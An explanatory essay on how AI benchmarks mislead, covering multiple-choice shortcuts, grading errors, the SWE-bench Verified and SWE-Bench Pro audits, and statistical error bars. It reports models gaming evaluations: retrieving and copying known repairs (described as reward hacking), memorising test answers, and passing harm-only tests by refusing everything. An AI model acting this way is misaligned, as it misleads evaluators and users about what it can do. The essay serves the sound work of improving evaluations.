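Multiple choice is the best-studied source of shortcuts, which are ways to raise a score without having more of the intended ability. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on a benchmark's training set if there was one, and otherwise on half of the test set, then measured its score on test questions it had not trained on.

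| Benchmark | Options per question | Score from guessing | Score from the options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% |

The options reveal so much about the correct answer because someone has to invent the wrong ones, and invented answers tend to differ from real ones in style, length or subject. MMLU-Pro, which was meant to be a harder MMLU, used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong answers. These lowered the expected score from blind guessing but gave the classifier more clues. The classifier beat guessing by 14 points on MMLU and by 31 on MMLU-Pro.

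Removing one clue to the right answer doesn't remove the others. In an earlier multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, the right answer was often the odd one out of four. A later version fixed this by giving each question only one wrong answer, but the classifier still scored 83% on it. Other researchers found that models could score 70% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without seeing the question, so they made a cleaned-up subset called GoldenSwag. The classifier scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

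The result for MMMU-Pro is the most awkward, because the benchmark is meant to test image understanding. Its predecessor, MMMU, has 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, each with a picture. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) reports that language models could answer some of them without the pictures, either because the picture was irrelevant or because the answer could be inferred from the options. The new version was meant to be more robust, but Chandak and colleagues' classifier got 51% of its questions right with neither the picture nor the question. If the classifier guessed blindly among ten options whenever it didn't recognise the right answer, it recognised the answer to about 46% of the questions and got the other 5% by luck.

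A clue can exist without any model using it. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model given the whole question may ignore the clues, and that the same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone when they hadn't trained it for that task. So the experiment doesn't show how much, if at all, such clues inflate published scores.

The other objection is that answering from the options alone sometimes takes real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it recognizes that the other three do not break down and infers that the question is about recycling. To separate these cases, *BenchMarker* had three leading models answer from the options and then guess the question. It counted a question as having a shortcut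 only if the majority answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. This is a fairer standard for single questions, though a model that infers an MMMU-Pro question from its options still answers without looking at the picture.

Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the options to remove the clues. The model writes its own answer, and another model compares it with the answer key. Some models changed places in the rankings when the researchers tried this, so the choice of format can affect which model looks better.

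### What could a model trained on the test still not do?

shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, draws a general lesson from the classifier experiment, having worked on it. People who write benchmarks often try to make scores as low as possible at launch, for instance by keeping only the tasks that a current model fails. The essay recommends a different exercise. Imagine training a model on many tasks like the ones in the benchmark until it scores 90%. What would the model have learned, and what would it still be unable to do?

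Suppose the team testing contract summaries grades only whether each summary gives the right renewal date. A model trained to score 90% on that test would be good at finding dates, but it could still miss the cap on damages, misstate who pays for repairs and write sentences that no tenant could follow. "Contract understanding" would therefore be the wrong name for the benchmark, and the team could either add tasks or choose a narrower name.

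A flaw in a benchmark can become harmful later, even if today's models don't exploit it. People usually defend such flaws as harmless, which may be true when the benchmark comes out. If the benchmark succeeds, though, developers will train towards it, and models tend to learn the easiest way to a higher score, whether or not the benchmark's makers intended it. The Qwen model, for instance, was far better at answering MMLU-Pro questions from their options after training than before.

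Evaluators can also look for shortcuts by training a small model on the dataset and reading what it writes. shash42 has found unexpected shortcuts in new datasets this way, and has also had success simply asking a coding agent to look for them. GPQA, the science benchmark, used a similar method to remove flawed questions before publication. These methods won't find every shortcut, but they do find the ones that a little training would exploit, which are the most likely to matter later.

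The exercise can also reveal a lot about a test that isn't multiple choice, such as PostTrainBench, in which AI agents train other models. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful data-centre chip. It gets no starter code or data, and it can use any method as long as it does not train on the test questions or swap in a different model. The final score is the average over four base models and seven target benchmarks, which cover maths, science, code, function calling (writing a correctly formatted request to a software tool), creative writing and health advice. Epoch AI says in its entry on *PostTrainBench* that the score "reflects broad post-training competence".

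In March 2026 the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. An agent could make early gains without much skill. *PostTrainBench* predicts that an agent could reach around 30% mainly by teaching the base models to follow instructions and format their output. A comparison in the paper supports this, since the untrained base models' average rose to 18.1% when the researchers showed them a few solved examples and dropped the chat formatting. On four of the seven benchmarks, these untrained models scored slightly or clearly higher than those the best agent had trained. The agent's advantage came mostly from function calling, where its models scored 75.9% and the untrained models 1.7%.

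Later agents did better, reaching 27.9% at best in a later version of *PostTrainBench*. According to shash42, the two best models at the time of writing, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, used distillation in most of their runs. They looked for worked reasoning from a stronger model, much of which is free to download, and trained the small model to imitate it. Reinforcement learning is hard to fit into ten hours on one chip, especially for tasks like creative writing, where a second model has to judge the results during training. A large part of the score therefore depends on finding the best available model to copy.

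Whether distilling a stronger model counts as a shortcut depends on what the score is meant to show. The benchmark's makers expected that high scores might require distillation, and a company that needs a good small model would value an agent that does it well. But people also read the score as a sign of how soon AI systems could improve themselves. A laboratory training the strongest model has no stronger model to copy, so an agent's skill at copying is poor evidence of how soon that could happen.

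### Good scores from unhelpful answers

A model can also get a good score by doing less. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how this happened with BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias along nine dimensions. BBQ's score runs from −1 to 1, where −1 means the model's answers strongly go against stereotypes, 0 means no bias, and 1 means they strongly follow stereotypes.

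Anthropic's researchers spent months comparing BBQ with similar evaluations before choosing it, and one of their best engineers needed a full week to get it running. Some of their models then scored 0 for bias, and the team was pleased with its progress. When they shared the result, a colleague who had helped create BBQ asked whether they had checked that the models were answering the questions. They had not, and the models were not answering, so the results were "technically unbiased, but they were also completely useless".

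A bias score of 0 is correct for a model that never answers, because such a model never favours one group over another. The mistake was to treat the score as evidence about a model that people could use. Reporting the share of questions answered alongside the bias score would have revealed the mistake immediately. This control is simple, and eight people had spent six months building BBQ, yet it took one of the test's developers to think of it.

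The same difficulty affects any test that only counts harm, since a model that refuses every request does no harm. Anthropic asked paid workers to talk to two models and choose the more helpful or the more harmless reply. The two qualities conflict, and the company admits that it does not know what balance to aim for or what score would be good enough. An evaluation can measure both sides of such a trade-off, but somebody has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

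### Testing both directions

BBQ's problem arose because a model could avoid one kind of error by never answering. A test is one-sided if it checks only whether a model does something when it should, or only whether it refrains when it should. Anthropic faced this problem when it built web search evaluations for its Claude app. Claude should search for the weather, which changes, but it can answer from memory who founded Apple. If a team tests only questions that need a search, it may end up with a model that searches for almost everything, which slows down simple answers.

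Suppose the test has 100 questions that need a search. A model that always searches scores 100%. If the team adds 100 questions that don't need one, that model's score falls to 50%. A model that never searches would also score 50%, so the team should report separately how often a model searches when it doesn't need to and how often it fails to search when it does. Otherwise the team can't tell whether the model should search more or less.

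Anthropic's team wrote questions of both kinds, but still had to revise the model's instructions and the evaluation many times before the balance was right. The team keeps adding questions as new problems come up.

A balanced set is good for finding errors in both directions, but it does not show how often users will encounter them. Suppose a model searches needlessly on 20% of the questions that need no search, and fails to search on 10% of those that do. On a set with equal numbers of each, it makes the wrong choice 15% of the time. If nine out of ten real questions need no search, it will make the wrong choice for users 19% of the time. To estimate that figure, the team has to know the population of tasks, which here means the questions people actually ask.

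The company testing its coding agent for honesty would also need some tasks where the software tests fail and some where they pass. If the tests failed in every task, an agent that always reported failure would get a perfect score.

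## Why is it hard to grade answers correctly?

Once the company has tasks for its honesty test, it needs a way to decide whether each of the coding agent's reports is honest. Suppose two of a program's tests fail, and the grader is a short script that gives a point to any report containing the word "failed". "Two tests did not pass" is honest but gets no point, while "None of the tests failed" is a lie and gets one.

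These are the two errors a grader can make. It can reject good work (a false negative) or pass bad work (a false positive). If a model does a share $a$ of the tasks properly, and the grader rejects a share $r$ of the good answers and passes a share $p$ of the bad ones, the model's score is

$$s = a(1-r) + (1-a)p$$

A believable score is weak evidence that the grading is sound, because grading errors can cancel out. If a model does 80% of the tasks correctly, and the grader rejects 10% of good answers and passes 40% of bad ones, the model gets 72 points for good answers and 8 for bad ones, for a score of 80%. That score is exactly right, although the grader was wrong about 16% of the answers.

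### Programs, models and people as graders

A program grades quickly, costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, so Anthropic recommends using one wherever the task allows. But it accepts only the kinds of answer its writer anticipated. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, which agents carry out by typing commands, required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the tests checked one particular location. In τ2-bench, a test of customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than expected, but the grader marked its solution as a failure.

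Even finding the answer in a model's response can be difficult. Lambert warns that a formatting mismatch can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents, found that the final answer broke the benchmark's explicit instructions in over 60% of failed tasks. Some of those answers may have been otherwise correct.

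Another language model, used as a grader, can recognise a correct answer even when it is worded unexpectedly. But it may grade the same answer differently a second time, and someone has to check its grades against experts' grades. Anthropic suggests giving it a clear list of criteria, having it judge each quality separately, and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

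A good model grader can also be expensive. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and a model grades the results against 8,316 criteria. Grading costs $66 per paper with a small model, o3-mini, but would cost about $830 with the larger o1. Grading the whole benchmark with o1 would cost $16,600, roughly twice the model fees for running an o1 agent on the same papers.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, compares models' judgments with those of experts. Model agents and experienced engineers examined the same 286 suspicious tasks from a coding benchmark and said what, if anything, was wrong with them. Where the agents had named a fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The two groups differed most over tests that were too easy to pass, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of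 the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

The comparison is indirect, because finding faults in a test differs from grading answers. A researcher also made the final decision on the agents' findings, so agents working alone might have agreed less. The 74% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the engineers agreed with one another. Still, the difference over lenient tests is a reason for caution, since a grader that overlooks missing checks will probably also pass incomplete work.

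People can grade almost anything, and their judgment is the usual standard for checking other graders. But they are slow and expensive, and they miss things even when several of them look at the same task.

### SWE-bench and the tests it borrowed

Code ought to be easy to grade automatically, because you can run it and see whether it works. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build *SWE-bench*, a benchmark made from real repairs. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept a request only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported problem, and it changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each repair, and kept only the repairs that made at least one failing test pass.

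This left 2,294 tasks. In each one, the model gets the problem report and the code from before the repair, but not the tests. Its repair has to pass the tests that failed before and, typically, about 50 that already passed. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Jimenez and colleagues considered it an advantage that a model could solve a problem in its own way. But programmers had written the tests to check one particular repair, often after a long discussion with the project's maintainers. Such a test can easily reject a different repair that works just as well.

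OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that one of the library's functions ignored a setting called "copy". The maintainers decided to phase out the setting, and the test passes only if the program displays a two-sentence warning, word for word. The user's report doesn't mention a warning, and the maintainers chose the wording in a discussion that the model can't see.

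To remove tasks like this, OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and recruited 93 software developers. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks and rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 excluded a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and 68.3% were excluded in all. That left about 539 tasks, and OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

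With the best harness tried, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks. They also removed some solvable ones. If the 1,699 tasks were typical of the whole benchmark, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the excluded tasks to reach 16% overall. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too severe, but preferred losing some good tasks to keeping ones it couldn't trust.

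That trust seemed justified for a while. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and found 14 of them invalid. From this they estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark was flawed.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49 of them the tests were too strict, in 26 they checked work that nobody had requested, and 7 had other faults.

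One of the strict tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted the diagrams it draws to show type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who added this feature put part of the code in a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, so they crash if it does not exist. The name does not appear in the problem report, so a model could add the feature correctly and still fail because it called the function something else.

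A task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, shows how a test can check unrequested work. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers $x$ that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

which means that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. A user reported that the function missed a solution for $n = 5$, $a = 17 \times 17$ and $p = 17$. Here $a$ leaves no remainder, so $x = 0$ is a solution, but the function did not return it. The SWE-bench task describes only this fault. The original programmer fixed two other reported problems with the function in the same pull request, and the tests cover all three. Models often made the repair they had been asked for and failed because they had not made the other two.

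The figure of 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 found difficult. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full set of 500. This is well above Brand and Denain's estimate, and it may be too low, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. A model that failed every flawed task and solved all the others would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score of 80.9%.

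That makes the best model look nearly perfect, but some models passed tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web framework in question, had added it around version 4.1.

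The recollection suggested contamination, meaning that the benchmark's tasks or answers were in the training data. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced details of the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced one of the repairs when given only the task's identification number.

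Strict tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. A model that has memorized the original repair can reproduce the name `get_annotation`, which a model that works out its own solution would match only by luck. On such tasks, a model that is worse at programming can outscore a better one.

The audit was also better at finding tests that reject correct work than tests that pass incorrect work, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed. Tests that pass incorrect work would mostly be among the tasks OpenAI left out. Brand and Denain had already warned that a model's fix could pass the tests and still introduce new bugs, in which case the published scores were too high.

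OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to prevent the faults that had spoiled the earlier versions. Its 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, come from 41 projects. People rewrote the problem descriptions and added lists of requirements. If the tests depended on particular function or class names, the task gave them. Reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad, and the team ran the original repair several times to exclude tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results.

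Deng and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the extra detail, the benchmark measures how well a model carries out detailed instructions rather than how well it copes with a vague request. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a rival benchmark, displays one Pro task whose instructions run to 6,008 characters and contain about 39 names from the code, a level of detail that few people would include when writing to a colleague.

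The detail did not make the grading reliable either. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI carried out another audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which then went through two reviews. In one, model agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

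Some tests were again too strict, and some descriptions left out things that the tests checked. Other descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the Open Library project whose description specified one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tests barely checked the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass.

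In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI retracted the recommendation. This time it did not name a replacement, and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models.

### How can a model pass a broken task?

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks is about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. If 249 are broken, as the engineers counted, only 482 are sound, and at least 105 passes were on broken tasks. These are minimums because they assume that the model solved every sound task.

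Some of these passes come from tests that are too lenient. The agents chose leniency as the main fault in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers chose it in about 69 (9.4%). Even if the model passed all of those tasks, it must also have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or at least 36 by the engineers' count.

A model may also have found and copied the original repair, which gets all the names right and includes the unrequested work. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the coding company Cursor examined how Claude Opus 4.8 solved Pro tasks and found that it had retrieved the known repair in 63% of its successes. The model's score fell sharply when Cursor sealed off the project's history and restricted internet access. Models are less likely to have copied the repair from memory. OpenAI found some contamination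 in Pro, but much less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete repair.

A "broken" task can still be possible to pass. A model may guess an unstated name correctly because the surrounding code follows a convention, and an engineer may call a task unfair even though a lucky or experienced programmer would pass it. The two reviews differed by 49 tasks, so deciding which tasks are broken involves some judgment.

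Retrieval is probably the most important explanation for the passes that lenient tests can't account for, because it works on almost every kind of broken task. But Cursor's figure comes from one model in one setting, and the model that scored 80.3% may have behaved differently. Checking this would require comparing that model's results with the list of broken tasks, but Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. He thinks every leaderboard should include a record of such checks and a separate score for the cleaner tasks.

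### Small faults with large effects

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research by running the original code. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. An Anthropic researcher then looked into the failures and found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some tasks involved random numbers, so nobody could reproduce their exact results. After repairs to the benchmark, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because the harness changed too, the grading faults explain only part of the 53-point rise.

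Developers have much more reason to investigate a disappointing score than a pleasing one. Anthropic's researchers, for example, did not question their models' bias score of 0 on the BBQ test until a colleague did. Over time, developers will remove the errors that make their own models look bad and leave many of those that make them look good.

A grading fault can also favour the wrong model. METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete by how long the tasks would take a person. The instructions for some of its tasks set a target score to reach, but the grader passed only results above the target. Anthropic reports that this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the target did better. Fixing this fault could change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

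The most extreme case of a grader passing bad work comes from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version. This is probably because airline rules forbid some of the customers' requests, so the correct outcome is an unchanged booking database, which is also the result when an agent does nothing. On those tasks, the grader passed an agent that ignored the customer as well as one that politely explained the rules. A working agent that scored 40% might therefore have been of little use.

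### When the answer key is wrong

Grading by exact match with an answer key can give wrong results when the key is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts, asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but Lambert gives three reasons why this is wrong. Chemists predict that oganesson is a solid and that it reacts with other substances, which noble gases hardly do. It also does not occur naturally on Earth, since only about five atoms have ever existed, all made in laboratories. A model that answered radon, a rare gas that does occur naturally, would lose the point.

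Checking an answer key written by an expert takes another expert in the same narrow field, and fewer people qualify as the questions get harder. Lambert says wrong answers in the keys are so common that scores on most evaluations level off at 90 to 95%.

Natural Questions, an older set of questions that people had typed into Google, reached this limit early. Wei used it for a long time, but stopped when GPT-4 became so good that if its answer differed from the key, the key was more likely to be wrong. A little algebra shows when this happens. Let the key be right on a share $k$ of the questions and the model on a share $m$, and suppose their mistakes are unrelated. The model is wrong and the key right on a share $k(1-m)$ of the questions, and the reverse is true on a share $m(1-k)$. The key is the more likely culprit when

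$$m(1-k) > k(1-m)$$

which simplifies to $m > k$. So the test stops being a reliable judge of individual answers once the model is more accurate than the key. Take a key that is 95% right. Against a model that is 90% right, the model is at fault in 9.5% of the questions and the key in 4.5%. If the model is 97% right, the figures are 2.9% and 4.9%. From then on, a model can only approach a perfect score by giving the same wrong answers as the key.

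In practice, a model's mistakes and the answer key's mistakes are related, because the model may have learned the same popular error that misled the person who wrote the key. The model's wrong answer then matches the key, so nobody has a reason to check it.

Wei adds that a researcher who checks why a model lost a point and disagrees with the grading may well give up on the evaluation. He advises test-writers to make the grading "extremely correct", even if getting the prompts and answer extraction right takes a long time.

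### What helps

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, an answer known to be right, for every task. If it passes, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one good answer. Evaluators can also check that submitting no work fails, which would have exposed the fault in τ-bench within minutes. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes both checks on 580 coding tasks. The reference solution passed every time. On one task the unrepaired code also passed, so the researchers removed that task.

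These checks should run on the machines that will run the evaluation, because a test can fail when software is missing or is the wrong version. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, because those are the ones Epoch AI has validated on its own systems.

But SWE-bench satisfied both checks from the start, because Jimenez and colleagues kept a task only if a test failed before the original repair and passed after it. The test that requires `get_annotation` accepts the reference solution and rejects the unrepaired code, but it is still unfair. Discovering this requires a second correct solution that differs from the reference solution.

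Some newer benchmarks include solutions for testing the grader. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks that engineers wrote specifically to test coding agents. Nearly half come with extra submissions that the grader has to classify correctly before release: alternative solutions, lazy ones and deliberate attempts to fool it. This checks whether the grader rejects correct solutions or accepts incorrect ones, but only for the solutions and tricks that somebody thought of.

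Tests of a program's behaviour can also miss the purpose of a task. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can move whole projects from an outdated technology to a newer one. The program should behave the same afterwards, so an agent can pass ordinary tests by copying the old code. The benchmark therefore checks that the move took place before it runs the tests, and six independent agents then examine the result.

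Anthropic recommends checking that two experts would agree on the verdict and that they could pass the task themselves. An engineer who tried to add type hints to pylint's diagrams from the problem report alone would probably have chosen a different function name, failed the tests, and discovered that they require a name the report doesn't give. Reading a task is less effective than attempting it. Three reviewers found no serious problem with any task in SWE-bench Verified, but at least 82 of the tasks were flawed.

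Experts can also write the standards that the grader applies. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* cites METR experiments in which models that scored well on SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks often produced fixes that a project's maintainers would have rejected. For its own benchmark, Cognition asked maintainers to write down what they would want from a change before accepting it. In the current version, described in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The maintainers' criteria come closer to what a project needs, but they may also reflect a maintainer's personal taste.

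Snorkel AI has an agent follow experts' instructions to write new tests for each submitted solution, so an unexpected function name is no longer a problem. But two models may get different tests on the same task, and the agent can make mistakes.

Someone has to read transcripts, whichever grader is used. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has done so, and it treats a task as probably broken if a strong model fails all 100 attempts. Transcripts of successes matter as much as those of failures, although people have less reason to read them. If an agent looks up the original fix and copies it, the code passes every test, and only the transcript shows that it was copied.

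## How precisely can an evaluation compare two models, and what does that cost?

Suppose the software company has repaired its honesty test, which now has 500 tasks and a grader that its engineers trust. The company's coding agent reports honestly on 400 of the tasks, or 80%, and a rival agent scores 81%. Before switching, the company needs to know whether the rival is more honest or the difference is due to chance.

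### The error in a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. The company cares about the agent's success rate $p$ over that whole population, which the score on 500 tasks only estimates.

Give each task a score of 1 or 0. The average score is $p$, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

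$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

If the tasks are independent, their variances add up, so the total over $n$ tasks has a variance of $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get a score divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the distance to expect between the score and $p$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 tasks and a score of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% interval therefore extends about 3.5 points either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%, well wide enough to include the rival's 81%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

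### Comparing two models task by task

If the agents had done different sets of 500 tasks, the errors in their scores would combine to give the difference a standard error of about 2.5 points, so two equally good agents could easily score up to five points apart. That is nearly as much as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which also has 500 tasks, rose in the half-year before OpenAI's February audit (six points).

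The agents did the same tasks, however, so the company can compare them task by task. On tasks that both pass or both fail, the difference is zero, and only the disagreements count. Let $d$ be the share of tasks that exactly one agent passes, and $\delta$ the gap between the two scores. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}$$

If the agents disagree on 10% of the tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points instead of 2.5. The company gets this improvement at no extra cost, but it still can't tell which agent is better, because the interval around the one-point gap runs from −1.8 to +3.8. The rival wins about 28 of the 50 tasks on which the agents disagree, and 50 tosses of a fair coin often split that unevenly.

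To shrink the interval until it just excludes zero, the company would need about 3,800 tasks, or 12,300 if the agents did different ones. Even 3,800 is too few to rely on. The measured gap varies from one sample of tasks to the next, so a true gap of one point would pass this test only about half the time. Miller's formula for planning a test adds a margin for this:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

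The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and the company would then need about 7,850 tasks.

Even that assumes two agents that tend to fail on the same tasks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts the correlation between leading models' scores on individual questions at 0.3 to 0.7. If two models each score about 80% and disagree on 10% of tasks, their correlation is almost 0.7. At a correlation of 0.3, they would disagree on about 22% of tasks, and the company would need roughly 17,600 tasks.

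Larger gaps take far fewer questions to detect. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions in one example, and concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. Wei recommends the same number. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks enough early in an agent's development, when one change may double its success rate.

### Related tasks

Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how a table of scores can mislead. Galleon wins by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 maths problems, and this is the only statistically significant difference between the models. Dreadnought seems to be ahead on the scores alone because it wins two of the three evaluations by larger margins. It leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, and by 2.7 on MGSM, which has 2,500 maths questions.

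HumanEval is simply too small. MGSM looks large enough, but its 2,500 questions are 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in Swahili too, so the translations add less information than new problems would. To allow for this, Miller adds a term to the square of the ordinary standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} r_i\,r_j$$

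Here $r_i$ is the score on question $i$ minus the overall score, and the sum includes each pair of questions from the same group once. If a model tends to do either well or badly on a whole group, most of the products are positive and the error grows. If the questions in a group are independent, the products roughly cancel.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this correction raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. You would expect an error that large from about 1,000 independent questions, roughly a ninth as many. You can't tell how much a test's questions overlap from their number alone. The correction raised the error by 88% on MGSM but by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

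Coding benchmarks probably have the same problem. The tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 projects, and a model that has learned one project's code well has an advantage on all of that project's tasks.

### Tests with few tasks

The bell curve is an approximation, and it fails when there are few tasks. If an agent passes 20 tasks out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean we could be certain the agent never fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true success rates they had set, and counted how often the formula's 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate. With 100 tasks, the intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks they did so even less often.

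They recommend a Bayesian interval instead. It starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $S$ successes in $N$ tasks, the probability of each rate is proportional to

$$p^{S}(1-p)^{N-S}$$

and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 successes out of 20, it runs from 84% to almost 100%. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, gives nearly the same answer.

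For the company's 500 tasks the correction hardly matters, since the Wilson interval runs from 76.3% to 83.3%. It matters for specialised tests, which tend to be small because they are expensive. CUAD, which tests how well models understand contracts, has 510 documents that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million. Large tests also become small when people split them into categories. Bowyer and colleagues point out that FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems.

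### Running the same test again

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can pass a task today and fail it tomorrow. Miller separates this randomness from the luck of which tasks are in the test. If a model tries each of $n$ tasks $K$ times, the variance of its score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{tasks}}$ describes how much the model's chance of success differs between tasks, and $V_{\text{answers}}$ how much its results vary on the same task. More tries reduce only the second part. Suppose the model's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{answers}}$ is 1/6. Two tries per task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but even a million could not cut it by more than two-thirds.

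Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the randomness. In his example of a true-or-false test, the model then always gets right a question it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it would otherwise get right 40% of the time. The variance between tasks rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which is the total variance of a single ordinary run, so the result is no more precise and repeating the test can't help. If the model answers without reasoning first, it is better to score it by the probability it gives to the correct answer, which has the same effect as asking infinitely many times.

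The developers of Olmo 3 measured how much scores vary between runs by running 14 models three times on each benchmark. Lambert reports the standard deviations.

| Benchmark | Variation between runs (points) |
|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval 3 | 1.24 |
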